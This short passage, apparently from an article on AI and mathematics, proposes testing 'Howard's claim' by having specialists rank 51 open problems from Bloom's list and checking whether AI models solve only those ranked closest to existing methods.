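Researchers could test Howard's claim on the 51 of Bloom's problems that were still open at the end of October. Specialists would rank the problems now by how close existing methods seem to come to solving them. If Howard is right, AI models should solve the problems ranked closest and keep failing at those ranked furthest, even with much larger budgets.
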